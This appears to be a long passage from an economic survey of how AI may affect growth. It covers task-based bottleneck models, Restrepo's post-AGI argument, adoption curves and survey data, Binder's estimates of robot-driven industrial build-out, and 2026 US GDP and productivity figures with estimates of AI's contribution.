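Jones and Tonetti take the elasticity of 0.3 not from the automation data but from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the studies also include cases where firms replace workers with machines within a task.

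The share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even as computers became far more powerful and widespread. This is consistent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. However, the share had risen from 3.7 per cent to about 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s, so a technology that spreads to new uses quickly enough can take a growing share of income even while its price falls steeply.

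The estimates of past automation are less secure. In January, Jones and Tonetti called their reliance on ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

Other assumptions hold growth down. The economy always invests 20 per cent of its output, although automation could make saving far more rewarding. People get better at each task by only 0.5 per cent a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Their assumption that the population grows by 1 per cent a year for ever raises growth instead, because it keeps increasing the resources for research.

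Growth in the model depends mainly on the rate at which machines take over human tasks. When capital's share of income is steady, output per person grows at roughly 1.43 times this rate, where 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), plus small contributions from other sources. At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, the number of tasks still done by humans halves about every 40 years, and growth stays near 2 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent would require a rate of about 6.6 per cent, which would halve the number of human tasks every ten years.

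This is much faster than the 4.2 per cent that Jones and Tonetti measure in computer manufacturing, the most rapidly automated industry they studied, but far slower than many AI researchers expect. Weak links keep growth low only if the list of human tasks shrinks slowly. If AI and robots do nearly all work by 2040, this model also produces explosive growth, even with an elasticity of 0.3.

### Replies to the argument

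The blogger Bayesian Investor makes this reply most directly, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once none of the weak links is human labour. The blogger expects robots to match typical workers at general labour around the end of this decade. On that timetable, growth would reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent break in the trend.

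The post's argument is weakest where it moves from office work to physical work. It relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and assumes that robots will follow the same pattern. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars succeeded in a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. General-purpose AI may shorten such delays, but rapid progress on computer tasks does not show by how much.

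The elasticity might also change. Past estimates describe machines that needed people to run them. Growiec and colleagues set the elasticity between AI and human thinking below 1 while AI remains a tool, making the two complements, and above 1 once AI can do every essential cognitive task alone. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes within any task that machines can do. The value of 0.3 applies between tasks, so diagnosis may remain a poor substitute for nursing even if a robot can do both.

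Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that very little in the model is specific to AI. In the January version that he criticises, each new idea makes machines better at all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. They would, but inventors have always earned most by removing the worst bottlenecks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects this incentive. The objection would change the forecast only if AI made research respond to bottlenecks faster than it used to.

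Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. This alone would change less than it seems to, because the model already allows machines that replace people completely. The effect depends on whether digital workers can do tasks that other machines cannot. His stronger objection is that AI could speed up research directly, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti fix the difficulty of research in advance and do not separate the ideas that improve AI from all others.

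Coey's best objection is that, in the model, better computers never make people better at the bottleneck tasks they still do. But a nurse whose AI handles the paperwork and watches the monitors can look after more patients, even if no machine can replace her. If some tasks always need people, the model's long-run growth rate equals the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 per cent a year, growth would eventually settle at 3 per cent, which is much faster but still far from explosive. Coey acknowledges that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

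Firms and households can also reorganise to need less of the scarce work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Builders could avoid much of the rewiring by using factory-made sections with cables already installed, and a drug that prevented dementia would make the night care unnecessary. It is harder to reduce the need for people to run a kindergarten, another of their examples. Because reorganisation takes time, the elasticity is probably higher over twenty years than over two, and the table above shows how much a modest increase can matter.

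### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, goes further in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) and argues that no bottleneck can depend on people for ever. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit.

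He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay at a fixed amount without becoming ever more valuable, and may include crafts, hospitality and design.

Suppose only people produce energy while computers expand the output of everything else. Energy becomes scarcer relative to other goods, so its value keeps rising. Because producing it with computers has a finite cost, doing so eventually becomes worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. People may continue to work in these areas, but they no longer limit output. The main result is that the economy then grows as fast as its computing power.

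If AI also does the science, growth is faster:

growth in output = growth in computing power × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

Here β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3.1, as Bloom estimates, and computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, the result is growth of about 26 per cent. A singularity occurs only if computing power itself explodes.

Restrepo's conclusion is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's. His first assumption is that machines can eventually do every task, and their model also produces explosive growth under that condition. He also explains that even an expensive machine is enough, because a bottleneck becomes so valuable that automating it is worthwhile at almost any price.

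Restrepo's model describes the end of the process but gives no date for it. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, eight billion human brains perform 80,000 to 8 million times as many operations as all computers together. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would take 16 to 23 years to catch up. AI might need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work, but the comparison shows that decades could pass between the invention of AGI and the economy Restrepo describes.

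In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that his result also requires AI to replace scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals, space and energy. But they show that his first assumption is stricter than necessary, because output can grow without limit as long as computers can do enough tasks for the rest to be supplementary.

### Services that people want from people

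Moll and Imas's relational goods are the hardest cases for Restrepo's first assumption. Jones notes that chess is more popular than ever, even though a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Thompson and colleagues argue that no amount of computing power could replace athletes, because spectators are paying partly to see human struggle.

Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. His argument is persuasive for medicine and therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for sport, where the product is a contest between humans.

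Whether such services hold back growth depends on how much people spend on them as other things get cheaper. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. If people spent most of a much larger income on live performances and human carers, GDP growth would slow as in the Baumol calculation. If these services kept only a small share of spending, humans could continue to do all the work in them and growth would hardly slow.

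Services that people want from other humans, such as championship chess, would not necessarily slow the production of machines, because building a robot factory doesn't require them. An economy could double its robots and power stations every few years while households spent most of their money on these services. GDP growth would then understate how fast industrial capacity was expanding. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that sport and dementia care may resist automation without being necessary for industrial expansion.

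### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Total GDP growth is a poor test for now, because small cost savings have nearly the same effect at any elasticity. The rate at which machines take over human tasks would be a much better one. Researchers could repeat Jones and Tonetti's survey every year and have people who know each job check the AI's answers. A rate that stayed near 2 per cent would support slow growth, while several years above 6 per cent would support the fast-takeoff forecasts. The survey would have to cover care, construction and repair, since automation could rise rapidly in office work without reaching physical tasks.

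The share of income that goes to computers is easier to track. If AI follows the pattern of earlier computing, this share should fall as AI gets cheaper. A lasting rise would suggest that AI is spreading to new tasks faster than its price is falling. A few years of high profits during a chip shortage would not be enough to show this, because owners of any scarce equipment can charge more for it.

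Researchers could also estimate the elasticity where AI has greatly reduced the cost of one step in a process. They could compare growth in code with growth in finished software products that customers use, or growth in promising molecules with growth in approved drugs. If the first increases tenfold and the second barely changes, the remaining steps are strong bottlenecks. Researchers would need to follow the same firms for several years, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool.

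Pay in the jobs people still do would give a later signal. Both sides expect electricians and nurses to earn more at first, as their work becomes scarce relative to everything else. If people remain essential, their pay should keep rising with output. In Restrepo's model, their pay eventually stops rising when it reaches the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If the economy kept growing rapidly while electricians' pay levelled off, that would be good evidence that their work was no longer a bottleneck.

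## How fast AI is adopted and how fast machines can be built

Forecasters who agree on which tasks AI will eventually take over can still disagree about growth in the next ten years, because a gain adds much more to annual growth if it arrives over one decade than over four. They have to make assumptions about how fast firms and workers will start using AI and, if they also expect AI to do physical work, how fast industry can build the necessary chips, power stations and robots.

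### The adoption curve

The standard formula for the S-shaped path that new technologies usually follow is the *logistic curve*:

share in use = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year in which adoption reaches half its final level, and k sets the speed of adoption. Adoption grows fastest at m, and it takes 4.4 ÷ k years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level.

Suppose AI will eventually raise GDP by 20 per cent, and that the gain grows in step with adoption:

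| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak boost to annual growth (points) | GDP gain ten years after adoption reaches 10% | GDP gain ten years after adoption reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.6% |

All three economies end up 20 per cent richer. But ten years after adoption reaches 1 per cent, the fastest has gained 15 times as much as the slowest. If the ten years start at 10 per cent adoption, the ratio is less than four. Adoption speed therefore matters most when a forecaster thinks adoption has barely begun. Korinek and colleagues start with people using AI for 10 per cent of the work it affects, which corresponds to the third column. A forecaster who counts only the work that AI does unsupervised would start much lower.

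### What electricity and computers suggest

The formula assumes that a technology's benefits arrive as soon as people start using it. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the benefits of electricity took about thirty years to arrive in both the United States and Europe. They expect a similar delay for AI, because it too requires firms to reorganise and invest.

They date AI from the 1990s, when systems that learn from data began to displace systems built from hand-written rules, so a thirty-year delay would end about now. The same delay counted from the release of ChatGPT would put the gains in the 2050s. The historical lag therefore gives little guidance until someone justifies a starting date.

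Aghion and Bunel also use the earlier technologies to estimate the size of the gain. They compare labour productivity growth before and during each wave:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) |
| Computers, United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) |

Growth rose by 1.3 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so they expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade. The task-based formula gives them a similar result, because their 0.68 points of TFP growth would become about one point of labour productivity growth if firms invested as much in response as the OECD assumes.

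The historical method includes the effects of reorganisation and new products, which the formula leaves out, but it attributes the whole acceleration to one technology. Aghion and Bunel exclude 1914 to 1920 to reduce the influence of the First World War, though European industry still had other reasons to grow quickly in the 1920s.

Both waves also ended, and growth afterwards was slower than before they began. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most buildings had one, and contrasts it with the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects on growth lasted longer. Which of these AI resembles depends largely on how it affects research.

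Economists who expect slow growth often cite these delays. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of them pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which spread several decades before they raised productivity. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Binder also expects AI that can do a whole job to enter firms more like skilled new staff than like cars or trains.

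The comparison between AI and a new employee is persuasive for AI that needs no supervision, since a firm can hire a capable person without redesigning its building. Most firms do not yet use AI without supervision, so the adoption lags of earlier technologies are still a reasonable guide to the next few years. Those lags are a less reliable guide for forecasts that assume more complete automation.

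### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about 25 to nearly 90 per cent. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains how the estimates differ. The consultancy McKinsey puts the share at nearly 90 per cent, but it asks individual respondents about their organisations, and 36 per cent of them work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The payments company Ramp finds that 55.9 per cent of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September. That figure leaves out free tools but includes subscriptions that nobody uses. The US Census Bureau gets the lowest figure because it asks a representative sample of firms, most of them small, whether they used AI in the past two weeks.

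The Census figures are the most useful for measuring how fast firms adopt AI because the Bureau repeats the survey every two weeks. The survey originally asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share saying yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and the share saying yes to that question rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

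A logistic curve fitted to either period gives almost the same speed, about nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. If this continued, half of US firms would use AI by around the end of 2028 and 90 per cent by 2033. This assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI. If many never do, adoption will level off sooner. The fit is close to the fastest row of the table above.

Short-term changes in the series can mislead. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11 per cent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Adoption has risen steadily since. At firms with at least 250 staff, it rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

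The title refers to another change of wording. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes dipped to 24.2 per cent and then rose to 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption well. In early 2025, around 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption matched this by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Over 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure for mid-June was 20.6 per cent.

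A larger share of workers than of firms report using AI, partly because large firms employ so many people and partly because some staff use it without a company policy. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 per cent of employed adults said they used it in May 2026, up from 40.7 per cent six months earlier. Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks. Daily use is much rarer, at 13 per cent in a February survey described in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*.

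### How much they use it

A firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts as an adopter, but the effect on GDP depends on how much of the firm's work changes. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to assist people with tasks, and only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

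Surveys of working time give similar results. Nordqvist reports that US workers used generative AI for 6.3 per cent of their work hours in May 2026, and that it saved 2.2 per cent of total work hours. In the quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the saving rose from 1.62 to 2.16 per cent of hours in the year to early 2026, an increase of a third.

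Anthropic's scenarios require AI's share of all work to grow each year, from about 35 per cent in the modest case to 140 per cent in the extreme one. The growth in time saved matches the modest case. Time saved is not the same as work done with AI, but it is the closest measure that researchers have tracked regularly.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Workers report their own time savings, and the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged theirs. A survey of workers may also miss tasks that AI completes unsupervised. Some of the fastest growth is in work that AI leads, as in Anthropic's own research. If other companies followed Anthropic a few years later, workers' time savings would greatly understate how much AI was doing.

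Executives also report limited use of AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 per cent had adopted AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, a little under half a percentage point a year, which is near the bottom of the OECD's range for the most exposed countries.

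Forecasters cannot fill this gap by looking at what AI is able to do, because a high exposure rating does not justify a high diffusion share. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, by the researchers behind the worker survey, concludes that the reasons some workers adopt AI and others do not may matter as much as the work it can do.

### Chips, electricity and robots

Spending on the equipment that runs AI is rising quickly. Tech Newsday reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is doubling its AI spending to $180 billion in 2026. But some economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect shortages of energy and chips to cap growth, because power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

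According to *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, from a series by Binder, the fastest large industrial plants open about six months after construction begins, while most factories take one to two years. Electricity is the hardest part of the system to expand quickly. Generation needs a lot of equipment and is already a large industry, so doubling it takes far more construction than doubling the small robot industry.

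Binder's case for a fast build-out starts from AI that can do any job a person can do remotely and could also control robots. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled physical work under intelligent control. Robots could then build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they need.

Robot hardware is already fairly cheap. Unitree, a robot maker, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of a worker who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person and ignores the cost of the AI. A robot working at half a person's speed for 40 hours a week would take 50 weeks to pay for itself.

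The number of hours a robot works also affects growth. A $30,000 robot that replaces one full-time worker costs about six months of wages. The capital-ratio calculation used earlier for a fully automated economy then gives growth of about 11 per cent a year. If the robot works around the clock, it replaces about four workers, and growth rises to about 34 per cent. Forecasts based on cheap robots therefore depend on assumptions about how reliably the robots run as well as what they cost.

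Binder calculates the maximum speed from *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In the model, he replaces the workers with robots and computers, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. With the production methods of 2017, the system doubles about every 15 months, or every 10 or 11 months if machines run continuously. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of what the system has to build.

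Binder's yearly doubling is much faster than the present economy's ratio of capital to GDP would allow. At a ratio of 3.5, even an economy that saved its entire GDP would grow by only about 24 per cent a year. Binder's economy grows faster because it produces mostly machinery, metals, energy and factories, and not the houses, shops and hospitals that make up much of today's capital but would not help it expand. He measures physical output and deliberately does not convert it to GDP, because prices would change too much, so a yearly doubling is not a forecast of 100 per cent GDP growth.

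### The first doubling

The present economy makes too little machinery to start growing at that rate. The second part of Binder's series models the transition, with consumption never falling below today's level. The table shows how long electricity output takes to double after full automation if machines run day and night:

| Maximum saving rate | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
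|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Doubling in 4.3 years means growth of about 17 per cent a year, and in 6.7 years about 11 per cent. The second doubling of electricity output is faster, taking 2.3 years with 50 per cent saving and a half-year delay. So even in this model, which Binder designed to find the fastest possible transition, the most rapid growth comes several years after machines can do everything.

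The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares the early years with an Epoch AI study of robot supply chains, which found that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

The weakest point in Binder's argument is the step from how fast growth could be to how fast it is likely to be. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's Forethought podcast with Binder, made this objection. The model has a planner who directs investment to whatever speeds growth most, but real companies would have to guess which machines would be profitable, and many would guess wrong. The model also starts from full automation, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to that. His results support fast growth after full automation, but they give no reason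 to expect full automation before 2035.

### Permits, finance and buyers

In the table, a year's delay in construction adds about three years to the first doubling. New capacity cannot help build more capacity until it is running, so the delay recurs in every round of growth. Slow construction therefore holds growth back far more than expensive robots do. Queues for permits or grid connections would have a similar effect, but a smaller one where companies could apply years in advance.

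Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed robots would become much richer than its neighbours. Such competition does not always work quickly. US power companies ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after 1978, while France and later China kept building them. The gains from full automation would be far larger than those from nuclear power, which makes a ban harder to sustain. Binder considers a few years of delay trivial compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable for a forecast to 2100, but a delay of five or ten years would make a forecast to 2035 badly wrong.

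Raising the money may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In a simplified version of the model, a robot sector that receives 13 per cent of GDP each year, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, doubles total output in about five years. With only 0.1 per cent, doubling takes about twelve years. Outside money matters so little because the sector reinvests everything it produces. But its owners then get no return for years, which they will accept only if they are confident the boom will come.

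Saving more than about 70 per cent of GDP would not speed up growth, because factories could not turn the money into machines any faster. Binder also thinks minerals would not be a serious limit, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and even much higher costs would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and without fossil fuels the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

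Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Reaching that level would take a little over three doublings, so people's wants would not limit growth in the early years, but their incomes might. Most people without that living standard live outside the countries likely to own the machines, and they could buy the output only if they had something to sell or received transfers.

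Firms' current plans are a more immediate reason for caution about demand. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8 per cent over three years, while cutting employment by 0.7 per cent. They therefore plan to use nearly half of the productivity gain to reduce staff rather than increase output. GDP would rise by the full productivity gain only if the displaced workers found equally productive work elsewhere.

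### Which speed to assume, and how an error would show

For the next two or three years, the evidence favours assuming that AI will have a slow or moderate effect on GDP. The number of firms using AI is growing fast, but the time it saves is still small and growing by only about a third a year. Large-scale physical automation has hardly begun. The evidence is much weaker for the 2030s because it describes AI that mostly assists people. A forecaster who expects AI to work alone by then has good reason to assume faster adoption than in the past, but not to assume that factories and power stations will be built as quickly as AI is adopted.

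Errors in these projections would soon show up in two measures of adoption. The first is the share of firms using AI. The three curves in the first table start at 25 per cent in November 2026 and reach about 34, 29 and 27 per cent a year later, so one year of data could rule out the slowest curve. The second measure, time saved, is more informative about GDP. If AI continues to save as much time per use as it does now, time saved should reach about 3 per cent of work hours by mid-2027 at the growth rate in Anthropic's modest scenario, 4 per cent in the substantial scenario and more than 5 per cent in the extreme one.

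Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows several early signs of physical automation. One of the best is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital, counting all suppliers. If machines made electronics with no human labour at any stage, the share would be 100 per cent. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly, as one would expect if robots were not yet building robots on a significant scale. Growth in electricity generation was slightly above its historical average, which the lab counts as mild evidence of a transformation.

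In Binder's model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months of full automation, while electricity output takes years to double. A surge in orders and prices for machine tools would therefore be an earlier sign than growth in electricity output that a slow forecast was wrong.

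## Checking a forecast against GDP and productivity data

Testing a forecast of AI's effect on growth starts with working out how large an effect it implies so far. Acemoglu's April 2024 estimate, spread evenly over ten years, implies that AI had raised TFP by about 0.16 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, which is far too little to detect. Aghion and Bunel's estimate implies about 1.6 per cent, which might just be visible. GATE's default result of 23 per cent growth in 2027 would be obvious. The data can therefore rule out a large early effect, but a small one would be very hard to confirm.

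### The latest figures

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP rose by about 1.1 per cent during the quarter, which would amount to 4.3 per cent if that pace lasted a year. Labour productivity in non-farm businesses grew at a rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

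| Growth, per cent | Third quarter, first estimate | Third quarter, revised | Over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4 | 4.3 | about 2.2 |
| Labour productivity, non-farm businesses | 3.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Hours worked, non-farm businesses | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Labour productivity, manufacturing | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Labour productivity, non-financial corporations | 8.9 | not yet available | 5.0 |

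Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence for or against a forecast. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of just 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Revisions are also large compared with the effects that forecasters are looking for. In August, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 per cent, which has since been revised to 2.2. That 0.7-point revision is seven times the boost that CBO expects from AI. One reason to trust the third-quarter figure of 4.3 per cent is that gross domestic income, which measures the same economy by adding up what people and companies earn, grew at 4.4 per cent.

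When the workforce is barely growing, productivity is a better test of a mainstream forecast than GDP, because higher productivity can keep GDP growth at its old rate without raising it. Over the past year GDP grew at close to its 2 per cent baseline, but people worked almost no extra hours, so nearly all the growth came from productivity. In the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, productivity grew by only 1.5 per cent a year. Someone looking only at GDP would miss this increase and might conclude that AI has had no effect.

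Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019. That is clearly faster than in the previous cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Syverson (2026) notes that productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year during the computing boom of 1995 to 2004.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes official TFP figures only once a year, so none yet covers the third quarter of 2026. Syverson says TFP has followed the same pattern as labour productivity in recent years. If so, extra equipment alone does not explain the pickup in labour productivity.

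### Is AI behind the pickup?

Erik Brynjolfsson made the most prominent case that AI is already visible in productivity data, in a *Financial Times* article in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to new employment figures, which cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In a country with about 160 million jobs, that revision raises growth in output per job by about a quarter of a percentage point if output is unchanged. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, however, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation.

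The timing favours the sceptics. Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT and when AI investment was still small. He suggests that the rise in new businesses and job changes that began during the pandemic is a better explanation. Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, also think that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds changes in immigration and a fall in temporary jobs to these explanations.

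AI could still be contributing now, even if something else started the acceleration. Workers' estimates of the time they save give a rough upper limit on that contribution. In the surveys by Bick and his co-authors, the share of work hours saved rose by about half a point in the year to early 2026. If workers had used all that time to produce more, AI would have added about 0.55 points to labour productivity growth over the year, or two-thirds of the 0.8-point gap in growth between this business cycle and the last. But people overestimate their savings, and The Economist cautions that they may not use the time productively. A true figure of 0.1 to 0.3 points seems more plausible.

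GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a comment from an Australian fund manager, offers a simpler explanation. Output held up while firms hired almost nobody, so output per hour had to rise. This is true by definition, but it doesn't explain why firms could produce more without hiring. GSFM says this is because spending on AI equipment raises output and needs little labour. Checking this requires knowing how much of the spending counts as American output.

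### What a $100 server adds to GDP

Suppose a US company buys a server for $100, and $70 of its value comes from abroad. Statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $70 for imports, so GDP rises by $30. They subtract imports to remove the foreign output included in the investment figure, not because imports make the country poorer.

Even the $30 adds to growth only once. GDP growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, so a company has to keep buying more servers to keep contributing:

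| Year | Servers bought | Investment | Imports | Amount in GDP | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 | $70 | $30 | +$30 |
| 2 | 1 | $100 | $70 | $30 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | $200 | $140 | $60 | +$30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$60 |

All of this happens whether or not the server does anything useful. Its usefulness shows up separately. Suppose a bakery pays $40 a year for AI that runs on the server. If the bakery sells the same bread with the same staff, the AI company gains $40, the bakery's profit falls by $40, and GDP does not change. If the AI frees enough staff time to bake another $60 worth of bread, GDP rises by $60, minus the cost of any extra flour. That extra bread is the productivity gain that the task-based forecasts are about.

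The distinction also matters for inflation. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that the AI build-out was pushing up demand and prices, and that productivity gains might ease prices only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

### How much growth came from AI spending

Estimates of AI's share of recent growth range from more than half to almost nothing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports the highest estimate, Slok's, which attributes 1.3 points to AI-related investment. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports a middle estimate of a third, which would be 0.7 points with growth of about 2.2 per cent.

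Subtracting imports lowers these figures sharply. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent. But Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that the net contribution of this investment to growth was close to zero after subtracting imports of computers and chips. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, so the true figure is somewhat higher. A month earlier, James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), also on Econbrowser, called the net contribution "more modest" and attributed most of the quarter's improvement to inventories.

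The most careful estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), covers 2025 and most of 2026. Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to calculate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra spending goes on imports, and that this share is about 90 per cent for computers but only 10 per cent for construction.

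On these assumptions, the boom has made GDP only 0.3 per cent higher. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, brings the total to 0.6 per cent. Because the boom started in mid-2024, each figure can be spread over about two and a quarter years:

| What the estimate counts | Points of GDP growth a year |
|---|---|
| Extra data-centre spending, before subtracting imports | 0.6 |
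| The same, after subtracting imports | 0.14 |
| Full effect in the model, including higher interest rates | 0.13 |
| Full effect plus higher share prices | 0.27 |

Interest rates matter because the economy was already close to full employment. When data centres compete with other projects for workers and loans, some of those projects do not go ahead. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Spending on other non-residential construction, apart from power, fell by 13 per cent over the past year. Slok's figure is more than twice Furman's even before subtracting imports, so he probably counts a wider range of spending, a shorter period, or both.

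Furman's result of 0.13 points a year may be too low. In *What If?*, he warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it using data from calm periods. But even tripling his result would give only 0.4 points a year.

Expressing these estimates as shares of growth is particularly unreliable. A contribution of half a percentage point would be 12 per cent of growth in the third quarter of 2026 but 250 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Headlines that credit AI with most of a country's growth are often based on a quarter when the rest of the economy was weak.

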